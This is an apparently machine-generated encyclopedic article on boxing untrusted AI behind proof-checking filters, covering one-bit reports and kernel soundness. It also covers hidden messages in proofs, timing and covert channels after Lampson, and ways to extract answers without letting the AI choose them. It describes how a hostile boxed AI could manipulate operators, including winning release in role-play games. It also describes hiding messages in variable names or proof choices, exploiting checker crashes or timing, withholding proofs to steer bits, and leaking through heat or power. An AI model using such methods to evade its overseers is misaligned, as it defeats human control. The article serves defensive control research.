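# Proof-checking filters for boxed AI systems

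## Boxes, oracles and proof checkers

A proof-checking filter is a program that stands between an AI in a sealed computer and everyone outside. The AI may submit any text, and the filter tests whether it is a correct proof of a theorem that people outside chose beforehand. The filter lets out only a proof that passes or, in the strictest version, only the fact that one has passed. AI safety researchers proposed this arrangement to get useful work out of an AI whose goals nobody can vouch for. Proof-checking programs are older than the proposal, and logicians and computer scientists have used them for more than half a century.

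### Boxed AIs and oracles

A boxed AI can affect the outside world only through channels its operators chose. Part of the box is physical. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a survey of such precautions, suggests a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals) in a concrete bunker, surrounded by explosives that a gatekeeper is willing to set off. An oracle is an AI meant only to answer questions. The standard treatment of the idea is *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. The two terms often appear together, but "oracle" describes only what the designers want the AI for, so if the design fails and the AI turns out to have other aims, only the box still restrains it.

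*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) distinguishes all-purpose question-answerers from domain-specific oracles, which are components that a larger system queries about one kind of question. Its example is the computer algebra system, software such as Maple or Mathematica that manipulates equations and integrals as symbols.

Restricting an AI to answering questions looked safer because an AI without limbs or factories cannot build anything, and because engineers understand physical barriers much better than they understand an AI's motives. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* adds that libertarians and communists would each want to give an autonomous AI their own idea of the good, but both would want an oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately. Designers of an oracle could therefore set aside most of the disagreement about human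 values.

An oracle is dangerous because people read its answers and act on them. It could flatter, bribe or blackmail its operators, supply brilliant technology with a hidden flaw, or make itself so useful that nobody dares to switch it off. Answers that are computer programs are especially risky. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (writing as paulfchristiano, 2010) gives the example of a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies and is also a destructive AI.

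Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, played a boxed AI in role-play games against people who would earn ten dollars if they kept him in. According to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, he persuaded three of the five to let him out. Five informal games are weak evidence about how a trained guard would behave with more at stake, though the persuader had only human intelligence. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume the worst case instead of estimating the odds. If at least one available answer would eventually lead to the oracle's release, and the oracle values release above everything else, a sufficiently capable oracle will give such an answer, whatever the question was.

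Operators can narrow the AI's output channel, for instance by allowing only "yes", "no" and "undetermined". This slows manipulation but doesn't make the answers true, and an AI that answers many such questions could still push its users in a direction it chooses. Arbital's *Boxed AI*, an entry in an online encyclopedia on AI safety, describes the field's central difficulty as finding a channel that is useless for manipulation but still carries information that matters. Theorems are a natural candidate because a machine can check a proof without any person reading it.

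### What a formal proof is

A formal proof is a derivation written so that a program can check every step against fixed rules. It must include the steps that proofs in mathematics journals leave for a trained reader to fill in, so even a proof of 1 + 1 = 2 takes several lines.

Write s(n) for the number that comes after n, so that 1 is s(0) and 2 is s(s(0)). Two axioms, which are the statements a proof may start from, fix how addition works:

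- A1: x + 0 = x
- A2: x + s(y) = s(x + y)

There are also two rules. A proof may substitute any numbers for x and y in an axiom. If an earlier line states that two expressions are equal, a proof may replace the first with the second. The derivation is as follows.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | s(0) + s(0) = s(s(0) + 0) | A2, with s(0) for x and 0 for y |
| 2 | s(0) + 0 = s(0) | A1, with s(0) for x |
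| 3 | s(0) + s(0) = s(s(0)) | line 1, with its s(0) + 0 replaced according to line 2 |

A checker starts at line 1 and reads the reason given for it. It fetches A2 from its stored list, replaces x with s(0) and y with 0, and compares the result with line 1 symbol by symbol, finding that they match. It checks line 2 against A1 in the same way. For line 3, the checker confirms that lines 1 and 2 come earlier, replaces s(0) + 0 in line 1 with s(0), and compares the result with line 3. Finally, it compares the last line with the requested theorem. If line 3 had ended in s(s(s(0))), the comparison would have failed at one symbol and the checker would have rejected the whole submission.

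The checker only copies, substitutes and compares, which requires no understanding of what a number is. Richer systems have more rules, but every rule requires the same sort of work. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, part of the documentation of a small program for proofs in arithmetic, explains several of these rules. To check a proof of "if A then B", the checker adds A to the list of assumptions and checks for a proof of B. To check a proof by induction, it looks for one proof that the statement holds for zero and another that whenever the statement holds for a number, it also holds for the next.

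The final comparison with the theorem as originally stated is important and easy to overlook. Without it, a correct proof of an easier theorem would pass the filter. Peano Lab therefore keeps its own copy of the original goal in a place that the proof-building code does not control.

### Finding a proof and checking one

A prover is anything that searches for a proof. It may be a mathematician, a search program or, in the filter, the untrusted AI. A proof checker accepts or rejects a submitted proof of a stated theorem and does no searching.

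Finding a proof by brute force takes far more computation than checking one. A reader's comment under *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* sets out the arithmetic. Checking an n-bit proof takes a number of steps roughly proportional to n. There are 2^n strings of n bits, so a prover that tries them all needs on the order of n × 2^n steps. When n is 100, each string is about a dozen characters of text, shorter than line 1 above. A checker can process one such string in an instant, but testing all of them at a billion per second would take about forty trillion years.

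Blind search is the worst way to find a proof, and both people and AI systems do far better by guessing which steps look promising. Most computer scientists doubt that a fast general method for finding short proofs exists, but nobody has shown that it cannot. Checking is also not always as easy as the comment suggests, because in some systems a single line may stand for a long calculation that the checker has to repeat. Sarma and Hay say only that checking often takes much less computation than producing a proof from scratch. Speed aside, a well-designed checker always finishes because it has a finite text to check, whereas a prover may search forever for a proof that does not exist.

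A certificate is a piece of data that lets a checker confirm a "yes" answer quickly. For example, finding out by hand whether 8051 is the product of two smaller whole numbers takes some patience, but anyone given the certificate "83 and 97" can multiply and see. A formal proof is a certificate for the claim that a theorem follows from certain axioms. As *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* observes, one certificate is enough to confirm a "yes", but confirming a "no" means showing that no certificate exists, which is usually much harder.

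For a filter around a dangerous AI, saving time matters less than being able to check a proof without trusting the prover. The checker examines only the proof, whose correctness doesn't depend on the prover's motives. *Provably safe systems* (2023) relies on this when it argues that people could accept proofs from artificial general intelligence (AI with human-level ability in all areas) whether or not it shares human aims.

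### What has to be trusted

Most people write formal proofs with a proof assistant, a program that fills in the small steps after the user names a strategy. The code that fills in these steps is large and changes often, so it is bound to contain mistakes. Designers therefore separate it from the kernel, the small part of the program that accepts or rejects proofs. Peano Lab's checker has 234 lines, and an automatic test checks that it uses no code from the search engine or the display. This separation follows a principle named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, which holds that a small program people can inspect independently should be able to check every formal proof.

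Proof assistants divide the work of building and checking proofs in two main ways, and this affects how well they suit a filter. In one design, named LCF after an early system, the proof-building program calls the kernel's functions as it runs, and only those functions can produce an object of the type "theorem". In the other, the prover writes out a finished certificate and the kernel checks it afterwards. Peano Lab uses this second design, as do the widely used assistants Lean and Coq. It suits a boxed AI better because the operators would much rather receive inert text than run the AI's program next to their kernel.

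Users want a kernel to be sound, meaning that it accepts no proof of a statement that does not follow from its axioms. A small oversight can make it unsound. In arithmetic one can prove that every number has a successor, written "for every x there is a y with y = s(x)". The rules allow any number expression in place of x. But if a careless checker allows y itself there, the result is "there is a y with y = s(y)", which means that some number is its own successor. That contradicts the other axioms of arithmetic, and in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction. An AI trying to get a false theorem accepted would need only one gap like this. Peano Lab's tests try this substitution, along with forged proofs of 0 = s(0) and swapped goals. Rejecting these attempts is good evidence of soundness, but does not prove it.

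The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold, including the checker, the hardware and software that run it, the axioms and the wording of the theorem. It can also grow unintentionally. Sarma and Hay describe a proof that x^5 is at most 5^x for every whole number x from 5 upwards, which the proof assistant Isabelle and the algebra system Maple could complete only by working together. Isabelle handled the induction, and Maple multiplied out (x + 1)^5. If Isabelle accepts Maple's results without checking them, all the relevant parts of Maple join the trusted base, and computer algebra systems do make mistakes. For example, they usually give the integral of x^n as x^(n+1)/(n+1), which fails at n = −1, where the answer is the logarithm of x. One remedy that Sarma and Hay discuss is to build the algebra system inside the proof assistant, so that the assistant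 proves each simplification.

### Where the idea came from

The filter originated in two posts that Christiano published in December 2010 on LessWrong, a forum with a strong interest in AI risk. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* he proposed running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it, and decrypting the output only if it passed an automatic test. A much later post, *FHE Can't Save Us* (2024), estimated that such encryption multiplies the computation required by between a thousand and a million, but the output test does not depend on the encryption. Christiano's second post, of 20 December, introduced a version of the filter that reports only success or failure, and a method for assembling a full answer from many such reports. Yudkowsky reduced the scheme to its simplest form in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*,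 an unfinished and undated dialogue. The AI submits proofs of theorems fixed in advance, working from the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms of set theory, which can serve as a foundation for nearly all ordinary mathematics; a verifier outputs a 0 or a 1, and thermite then destroys it. One of the dialogue's two speakers grants that this might work but doubts that it would be useful. In 2017, Sarma and Hay started from existing software. They proposed mathematical programs as limited oracles that researchers could already study and make more reliable, and they called for proof checkers that would cover algebra systems and proof assistants working in combination. Their checkers would verify the mathematics inside a larger AI system, whereas Christiano and Yudkowsky put theirs at the only exit from the box.

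## A filter that reports only yes or no

Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* describes a hostile genie in a bottle whose owner can screen everything it says. The owner might let through only messages that solve a stated problem, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Christiano rejects this filter because a valid proof might also contain an encoded threat, which could trick its readers into giving the genie more influence. His strictest version discards the proof and tells the owner only whether the genie succeeded. It is called a one-bit filter because a yes-or-no answer is one bit of information.

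### One question, step by step

A complete run of the one-bit filter answers a single question.

1. People outside the box write a theorem in a formal language and give it to the checker together with the permitted axioms. They also set a maximum length for the proof, a deadline for submitting it and a slightly later time for the report.
2. They start the AI and give it the theorem.
3. The AI may submit one text before the deadline.
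4. The checker tests the text. It records "yes" if every step follows the rules and the last line is the chosen theorem. In all other cases it records "no".
5. At the time set in advance, the filter releases the recorded answer.
6. The operators destroy the submitted text and everything in the AI's memory.

"All other cases" covers an empty submission, nonsense, a proof that is too long and a correct proof of a different theorem. It must also cover a checker crash. If a crash left the output blank, people outside would see three possible outcomes, and an AI that knew how to crash the checker could choose any of them whenever it had a proof. Ten questions would then allow 3^10 = 59,049 sequences of outcomes instead of 2^10 = 1,024. A simple timer that sends "no" unless the checker has recorded "yes" removes the third outcome.

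Wiping the AI's memory prevents it from using one question to prepare for the next. Christiano likewise uses a new genie for every question, although several commenters thought that separate genies could still coordinate by predicting one another. Destroying the proof is harder on the operators, who will probably want to read it. One comment under *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* points out that mathematicians usually learn more from a proof than from knowing that the theorem is true. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for instance, made great progress on a broader conjecture that others completed a few years later. Operators who have just learned that they have a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on disk will be tempted to look, so it is better if the destruction is automatic.

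Christiano also rewards a genie for a "yes" and punishes it for a "no", since it might otherwise withhold a proof it could have given. These incentives affect how useful the filter is, but not whether a "yes" is true.

### Why the proof stays inside

A correct proof can carry a message because its author makes choices that do not affect its correctness. In the three-line proof of 1 + 1 = 2, lines 1 and 2 do not depend on each other, so the prover can put either one first, and a reader who knows the code can take one order to mean 0 and the other to mean 1. A prover can send much more by adding lines that the proof does not need. Under axiom A1, x + 0 = x for any number x, so the prover may insert 8 + 0 = 8, 5 + 0 = 5, 12 + 0 = 12 and 16 + 0 = 16. If A is 1, B is 2 and so on, these lines spell HELP. The checker would accept the seven-line version because every line follows the rules and the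 last line is still the theorem.

Before releasing the proof, a program could delete unused lines, sort the rest into a standard order and rename the variables. That would remove HELP, but subtler messages would remain. Suppose a long proof has 100 places where either of two arguments would work. The prover chooses one at each place, so the finished proof can carry 100 bits, or about a dozen characters of text, even though it has no unused lines.

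The filter eliminates incorrect proofs but leaves the AI free to choose among the correct ones. According to one commenter on Christiano's post, an AI asked directly for an answer would pick one that is "correct, honest, and maximally poisonous to you". *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* had already noted that an AI can influence people by its choice of solution whenever a problem has several. To prevent this, Christiano proposed reconstructing a proof from many one-bit reports, so that the AI never selects the text.

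Cryptographers have met the same difficulty in zero-knowledge proofs, which convince somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio found that a country sponsoring terrorism could use one such scheme, meant for checking passports, to pass on 500 new words of secret information each time an official verified a tourist's passport. *Steganography Free Zero Knowledge* (2023) traces the problem to the random choices that such protocols allow (steganography means hiding a message inside innocent-looking data). Most cryptography needs randomness, so its protocol fixes the random choices in a preliminary stage, after which an observer can detect any departure from the prescribed behaviour. Another approach is to allow only one valid proof of each statement. Quach, Tyner and Wichs (2025), in *Unique NIZKs and Steganography Detection*, report that this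 is possible for one class of zero-knowledge proofs under strong assumptions, and that some strong assumption is unavoidable.

These results show how much information a message can carry undetected by the program that verifies it. They do not apply directly to a boxed AI, because formal proofs need no randomness and the passport trick needs a receiver who knows the code. But if the readers are ordinary people, the AI may not need a secret code, since it can spell out words in its variable names.

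Instead of discarding the proof, one could forbid hidden messages and punish AIs that send them. Negozio (2025), in *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, proposes keeping several superintelligent AIs in separate boxes. Each submits proofs, in ordinary language, that it is aligned (that it has the aims people want it to have), and the others check them. An AI that exposes a hidden message in another's submission gains an extremely large boost to its reputation, and the sender is terminated immediately. Negozio sets aside messages that nobody detects, reasoning that nobody has received them. But the intended recipient could read a message and not report it. The rule therefore works only if the recipient values the reward for reporting more than whatever the message offers. A one-bit filter needs no such rule because no text from the AI reaches anybody.

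*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) is sceptical of using machine-checkable proofs to make a dangerous AI's output safe. It says any verification mechanism is likely to have vulnerabilities, "especially if the outputs are ever shown to a human". Discarding the proof means no human reads it, but the checker still has to process whatever the AI writes.

### Why the report comes at a fixed time

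If the filter answered as soon as it had a valid proof, the AI could send information by choosing when to supply one. This would be a timing channel, which Shmatikov defines in the lecture slides *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* as one that transmits information by when something happens rather than by what happens.

Suppose the AI has ten minutes to submit a proof and observers can time its submission to the second. An AI that already has a proof can submit it in any of 600 seconds or not at all, so there are 601 distinguishable outcomes instead of two. That is about 9.2 bits per question, so the answers to ten questions could carry about 92 bits rather than ten. With millisecond timing, both figures would roughly double.

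Under Christiano's rule, the filter accepts messages only during a fixed period, for example the first ten minutes, and always reports exactly when that period ends. A comment under *how to safely use an optimizer*, a post about getting answers from an untrusted AI, treats the same precaution as obvious. In practice, the report should come somewhat after the deadline, because the checker needs time to read a proof that arrives at the last moment. Checking a short proof can require a long calculation, so the operators should also limit the checking time and count an unfinished check as a "no".

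The rule has to cover both answers. If the filter reported "no" as soon as it found an error, even an AI without a proof could send a signal by choosing when to submit nonsense.

### What the two answers guarantee

A "yes" means that the chosen theorem follows from the chosen axioms. As long as the checker is sound, the AI can never cause a false "yes", because the filter reports "yes" only after verifying a proof. One reader of *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* worried that genies without solutions might go on strike and force people to check every "yes" by hand. Christiano replied that a genie without a proof has no influence, since nothing it sends will make the filter report success.

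A "no" means only that the checker did not accept a proof in time. The theorem may be false, or it may be true but impossible to prove from those axioms. It may also have a proof that the AI could not find, or the AI may have found a proof but withheld it or exceeded the length limit. People outside the box cannot tell from the report which of these happened.

The filter also limits how much the AI can communicate. If people ask k questions and each answer is "yes" or "no", there are at most 2^k possible transcripts, where a transcript is the complete list of answers. This holds even if people choose each theorem to ask about after seeing the previous answers, provided they follow a rule fixed at the start, because the answers then determine the questions. By contrast, a page of 2,000 characters, at eight bits per character, has 2^16,000 possible contents.

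Often the AI has even less freedom. It can turn a "yes" into a "no" by submitting nothing, but it cannot get a "yes" for a theorem it cannot prove. If people fix ten theorems in advance and the AI can prove only three, the other seven answers will be "no", so it can choose among 2^3 = 8 transcripts rather than 1,024.

The truth of a "yes" and the limit on communication depend on different parts of the machine. A flaw in the checker may allow a false "yes", but the AI still sends at most one bit per question if a separate device controls the output line. A leak from the box breaks the limit of 2^k but does not by itself make any "yes" false.

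### From one bit to safety

Limiting an AI's output to a few bits is not enough to make it safe, because those bits may concern something important. The full safety argument depends on five premises.

1. Nothing leaves the box except through the filter.
2. The checker is sound.
3. The axioms are acceptable, meaning that they do not contradict one another and people have good reason to believe them.
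4. The AI did not choose the theorem.
5. People can act safely on either answer.

If the filter's "yes" or "no" is all that leaves the box, the AI can affect the world only through that answer. A sound filter reports "yes" only when the theorem follows from the axioms, so people who accept the axioms can treat the theorem as true. The AI did not choose the theorem, so it cannot use the question to send a message. People can therefore act safely on either answer, whatever the AI wants.

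The axioms need more attention in some applications than others. Mathematicians have used Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory for about a century without finding a contradiction in it. But a theorem about a bridge or a drug also needs axioms about steel or human cells, and those may be wrong. The filter would then be reporting "yes" for a valid proof from false assumptions.

The rule that the AI must not choose the theorem is easy to break by accident. If the AI could propose theorems, its proposals would reach people as text, with as much room for hidden messages as a proof. The AI can also influence the choice by withholding a proof, if researchers respond to the unexpected "no" by trying a different theorem. To follow the rule strictly, people have to settle the list of theorems, or the method for choosing them, before the first run.

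Whether people can act safely on either answer depends on what they plan to do with it. Suppose a laboratory will abandon a safety method unless the AI proves that it works. A hostile AI could make the laboratory abandon the method by submitting nothing, so the laboratory should ask only if it would be content to receive a "no" for any reason. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* explains that a single bit makes this check manageable, because people who can explicitly consider everything the AI is able to do can be fairly confident that it will not think of something clever. They can be less confident as the number of questions grows, because they need a safe response to every possible sequence of answers, not just to each answer. They could write out plans for the 1,024 possible sequences from ten questions, but forty questions have more than a trillion.

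Some critics think even one bit could be too much. A comment under *how to safely use an optimizer* gives the example of an AI that designs a plan for curing cancer and secretly controls one choice in it, between two respectable database programs. The AI picks the one that used to ship with a default password, an outsider gets in, and the AI's code leaks onto the internet. The reply was that this example gives the AI control over an unusually important bit. Operators of a one-bit filter choose the question their bit answers, so they can avoid one on which so much depends. The bit will still matter somewhat, because they would have no reason to ask a question whose answer wouldn't change anyone's actions.

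Another commenter on the same post suggests that, depending on how chaos theory and quantum randomness work, the remote consequences of one maliciously chosen bit might substantially raise the chance of disaster. To exploit this, an AI in a sealed box would have to predict how the world would develop after a "yes" and after a "no". There is no evidence that any system could do this, but the 2^k limit does not rule it out. A third commenter wonders whether an AI could conquer the world with "one awkwardly delivered kilobyte or less", and answers "Maybe". At one bit per question, an AI would need about 8,000 questions to send a kilobyte, so operators have a practical reason to ask few.

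### Lampson's confinement problem

The filter assumes that nothing else leaves the box. Computer scientists were studying that premise decades before anyone proposed the filter. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The program might do its job badly, or it might leak the data to its owner. Bad work shows up as wrong outputs, but a leak generally leaves no evidence. Lampson called the task of running a program so that it cannot leak the "confinement problem".

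Some of the leaks he lists are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can open. Others use features that nobody designed for communication. On some systems, one program cannot open a file while another is writing to it. The sending program can therefore signal 1 by holding a file open and 0 by closing it, and the receiver learns which by trying to open the file. Lampson uses three files to send a stream of bits this way, without passing any data through their contents. One file carries the bit, another signals that the bit is ready, and the last confirms that the receiver has read it.

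He sorts the leaks into three kinds, each of which has a counterpart in a one-bit filter.

| Kind of channel | Lampson's example | Counterpart in the filter | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | A temporary file that the owner reads before the program deletes it | A submitted proof left on a disk | Destroy the disk |
| Legitimate | The bill for running the program | The yes-or-no report | Fix its form and its time |
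| Covert (not meant to carry information) | The program's effect on the speed of the computer | Power use, heat and radio emissions | Shield the box and keep its workload constant |

The bill is the closest parallel to the filter's report. The customer cannot eliminate it because the owner has to receive a copy, but restricting its form can reduce the information in it to a few bits or tens of bits. Lampson also requires a confined program to be memoryless, which means it keeps nothing from one use to the next. Wiping the AI after each question meets this requirement. The fixed reporting time is an example of a rule he calls masking, which requires that the customer, rather than the program, determine everything that enters a legitimate or covert channel. Enforcing this rule may involve slowing the program down or making the disk do unnecessary work.

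A boxed AI is in some ways easier to confine than the programs Lampson considered. Those programs shared a computer with other users, and he judged it impractical to forbid them all contact with other software, since even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. An AI can have a computer to itself, where no other program can detect changes in speed, and it only has to pass one text to the checker.

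But running the AI also produces heat and electromagnetic radiation, and *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* observes that it is hard to say what a superintelligence could do with them. This worry led Christiano to propose encrypting the AI's computation. Negozio's protocol assumes that the boxes work and does not cover electromagnetic, acoustic or thermal leaks.

Lampson points out that a program can send a message through a noisy channel if it has any nonzero effect on the system, however small, although the message may travel very slowly. If an AI could leak one bit per second through its power consumption, it would send 600 bits during a ten-minute run, compared with one bit through the filter.

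Lampson's examples require an observer who knows the code. The AI may have no such partner, and people cannot learn anything from the temperature of a computer in a bunker if they do not measure it. Operators should therefore treat records of temperature and power use as outputs of the AI and destroy them along with the proof. This would not help against an AI that broke into the checker's computer or a device connected to it, because that attack does not require anyone to decode a message.

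One commenter on *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* suggested that an AI could influence its guards without sending them anything. It might create extraordinary people in its mind, and guards who knew this was possible might hesitate to destroy the AI and those people with it. A reply pointed out that such an AI would pose this danger boxed or not. That is a fair defence of the box, but the one-bit filter requires operators to destroy an AI after every question, so they would face the dilemma each time.

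The main problem with the premise is that nobody can be sure they have found every channel. Lampson thought the number of channels was surprisingly large but finite, and that a rigorous way to identify them all was unlikely to exist for even a moderately complex system. He offered only the full range he could think of. In 2026, several AI developers found that their test environments were less isolated than they had believed. Those environments were not one-bit filters, and a purpose-built box would have far fewer connections to overlook, but the developers' confidence had been poor evidence of isolation.

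For customers who can tolerate some leakage, Lampson suggests limiting the capacity of the covert channels instead of trying to close them. A filter's operator can do this by shortening the run. At one bit per second, cutting the run from ten minutes to one reduces the leak from 600 bits to 60, but it also gives the AI only a tenth of the time to find the proof.

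## Recovering a full answer without letting the AI choose it

A "yes" from a one-bit filter shows that a solution exists, but the solution stays in the box until the operators destroy it. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano argues that the operators can also recover the solution by asking enough questions. The answers determine it digit by digit, so the operators never read a text that an AI selected.

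### One digit at a time

Suppose people want a proof of some theorem, written as a string of 0s and 1s. They first ask for a proof one bit long. The filter reports "no", so they destroy that AI, start a new one and ask for a proof of two bits. They go on like this until the filter reports "yes", perhaps at ten million bits. Then they ask for a proof of that length beginning with 0. If the filter reports "no", they ask for one beginning with 1. Once they have the first digit, they find the second in the same way, and so on until the string is complete.

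The same procedure works for any problem whose solutions a program can check. Take the task of finding a divisor of 1001 between 2 and 15, written in four bits. The valid answers are 7 (0111), 11 (1011) and 13 (1101). The length is already known, so the operators ask only about digits. The filter divides 1001 by the submitted number and compares the number's opening digits with the ones requested. An honest prover here means one that submits a valid answer whenever it has one, and it leads to these reports:

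| Requested opening | Candidates | Submission | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 7 | 7 | yes |
| 00 | 2, 3 | none | no |
| 01 | 4 to 7 | 7 | yes |
| 010 | 4, 5 | none | no |
| 011 | 6, 7 | 7 | yes |
| 0110 | 6 | none | no |
| 0111 | 7 | 7 | yes |

The last "yes" confirms that 7 (0111 in binary) divides 1001, whatever the AI wanted. The order of the questions determined which factor the operators found, so the AI couldn't choose 7 over 11 or 13. If the operators had tried 1 before 0 at every step, the same honest prover would have led them to 13.

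The safety argument differs from the one for a single question. A ten-million-bit proof carries ten million bits out of the box, however slowly, and nobody can prepare a safe response to every possible sequence of answers. The operators are protected because an honest prover can produce only one sequence. One commenter on Christiano's post described this as "taking away all degrees of freedom besides correctness".

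A dishonest prover has more control over the answer. If no AI ever submits 7, the first report is "no" and the search ends at 11. Christiano hoped that rewards and punishments would prevent this, but he later added a note saying that the scheme doesn't work. The AIs would still have to withhold answers consistently. If the filter reported "yes" for 0 and then "no" for both 00 and 01, the operators would know that something had gone wrong, because every number beginning with 0 begins with either 00 or 01.

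The procedure is also slow. It takes up to two questions per bit, so reading off a ten-million-bit proof could take twenty million questions. If the checker needs about ten million steps per proof, the total is 2 × 10^14 steps, which takes a little over two days at a billion steps per second. But twenty million AI runs of ten minutes each would take about 380 years. Finding the proof's length one bit at a time adds another ten million runs, although the operators can cut this to about 24 by asking for a proof of *at most* a certain length and halving the range each time.

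### Random constraints

In Christiano's faster method, the operators add random conditions until only one solution meets them all, and then let the filter release that solution in a single message.

The idea comes from Valiant and Vazirani's 1986 paper, *NP is as easy as detecting unique solutions*. They asked whether certain search problems are hard only because they have many solutions, and found that a problem with a single solution can be just as hard. Their proof needed a way to reduce many solutions to one without knowing any of them.

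Coin tosses determine each random constraint. One toss for each position in the string decides whether to include that digit, and a final toss decides whether the included digits must add up to an even or an odd number. Any given solution has a one-in-two chance of passing. For example, a constraint on the divisors of 1001 might require the first and third binary digits to add up to an even number. The sum is 0 + 1 for 7, 1 + 1 for 11 and 1 + 0 for 13, so only 11 passes. A single random constraint has a 3/8 chance of leaving exactly one of the three divisors, and each is equally likely to be the one left.

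With N solutions and k constraints, about N/2^k solutions should remain. To narrow a million solutions to one therefore takes about twenty constraints. The operators don't know N, so they can't calculate the right k, and Valiant and Vazirani's procedure picks k at random. Dell, Kabanets and colleagues write in *Is Valiant-Vazirani's isolation probability improvable?* that this procedure leaves a single solution with a probability of at least some constant divided by n, where n is the number of bits in a solution.

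Operators of a boxed AI can write out a long list of random constraints and ask whether the AI can find a solution that meets the first k of them. Extra constraints can only eliminate solutions, so the honest answer changes from "yes" to "no" only once as k increases, and a binary search finds where. Just before the change, one or two solutions usually remain. If several remain and the next constraint eliminates them all, the operators start again with a new list.

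Christiano estimates that this method could extract a trillion-bit proof with about 80 questions. A trillion is roughly 2^40, so finding the length by repeated halving takes about 40 questions. An n-bit string has 2^n possible values, so the number of constraints needed is at most about n, and finding that number takes about 40 more questions. At ten minutes each, 80 questions take a little over thirteen hours. Extracting the proof digit by digit could take two trillion questions, or about 38 million years at the same rate.

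The drawback is the last step, in which the filter passes on a whole message from the AI. Christiano requires that the AI be able to think of only one message that will get through, because with two it could choose between them. If it pretended to fail twenty constraints before it had to, it would have about a million messages to choose from and could send the worst.

The operators can test for this by asking for two different solutions that both meet the constraints. If the filter returns "yes", they need to add more constraints. If the prover is honest, a "no" means it has found at most one solution. But the filter would also return "no" if the AI had two solutions and withheld them.

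### Why a "no" is harder to prove

Both methods record a "yes" only when the AI submits a certificate that passes the filter's check, and otherwise record a "no". One reader of *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* noticed in 2010 that this lets the AI choose some of the bits by withholding a valid certificate.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. In coNP, every "no" has such a certificate. The question "Is there a proof of this theorem that is n bits long and begins with these digits?" is in NP, because the proof itself is the certificate. Most researchers believe that NP and coNP differ, but nobody has proved it.

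Some "no" answers do have short certificates. For example, the factorisation 7 × 11 × 13 gives all eight divisors of 1001, so it shows that neither 2 nor 3 is a divisor. More generally, the operators can ask for a formal proof that no solution exists, but such a proof may be enormous.

The best-studied case is satisfiability, or SAT, which asks whether a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not" can be made true by some choice of values. Those values are enough to prove a "yes". For a "no", a solving program can produce a refutation by deriving new statements from the formula until it reaches a contradiction. If the formula requires "x or y", "x or not y" and "not x", for instance, the program derives x from the first two conditions, which contradicts the third.

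That refutation takes two steps, but others are far longer. Czerner, Esparza and colleagues (2024), in *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT*, report certificates of hundreds of gigabytes and, in extreme cases, hundreds of terabytes. Some families of formulas provably have no short refutation of this kind. In one family, which expresses the false claim that n + 1 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only n holes, the shortest refutation grows exponentially with the size of the formula.

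### Proof by questioning

In an interactive proof, the prover answers a series of questions instead of supplying the long certificate. The verifier is a fast program that asks the questions, some of them random, and then accepts or rejects the claim. An honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim, but no prover, however much computing power it has, can convince it of a false one except with a tiny probability.

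The verifier's questions must be random. If the prover could predict every question, it could write out the entire conversation in advance, and that text would be an ordinary certificate. Random questions let the verifier check far more. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that IP equals PSPACE. IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs with a polynomial-time verifier, and PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, no matter how long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP and coNP, so every correct "no" to a SAT question has an interactive proof.

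The central technique, the sum-check protocol, starts by turning a formula into a polynomial that equals 1 where the formula is true and 0 where it is false. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x and y" becomes xy. Summing the polynomial over every combination of 0s and 1s gives the number of solutions, so "there is no solution" becomes "the sum is 0".

For example, the formula "x and y" has the polynomial xy. Its values at the four combinations of 0 and 1 are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the sum is 1. All arithmetic in the protocol uses remainders after division by a prime number, here 101.

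1. The prover states the total. It also sends a polynomial p(x), which should be what remains after adding up the values for y = 0 and y = 1. An honest prover sends p(x) = x·0 + x·1 = x.
2. The verifier checks that p(0) + p(1) equals the stated total. Here 0 + 1 = 1.
3. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 40, and calculates p(40) = 40.
4. The prover must now justify the smaller claim that 40·0 + 40·1 = 40. With only one variable left, the verifier can check this itself.

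Suppose a dishonest prover wants to show that "x and y" has no solution, so it states a total of 0. It cannot send p(x) = x, because 0 + 1 is not 0, so it sends p(x) = 2x − 1, which gives −1 + 1 = 0 and passes step 2. But at x = 40 this polynomial gives 79, while the verifier's own calculation gives 40, so the verifier rejects the claim. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and these two cross at x = 1, so the verifier would accept the false claim only if it picked 1, which has a probability of 1/101.

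With more variables, each round replaces one variable with a random number, as *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) sets out in general form. After n rounds, the verifier evaluates the original polynomial at only one point instead of adding up 2^n values. *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) explains why a false total rarely survives. In the first round where the prover sends a wrong polynomial, it differs from the right one by a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d. The two therefore agree at no more than d points, and the random number would have to be one of those points for their values to match.

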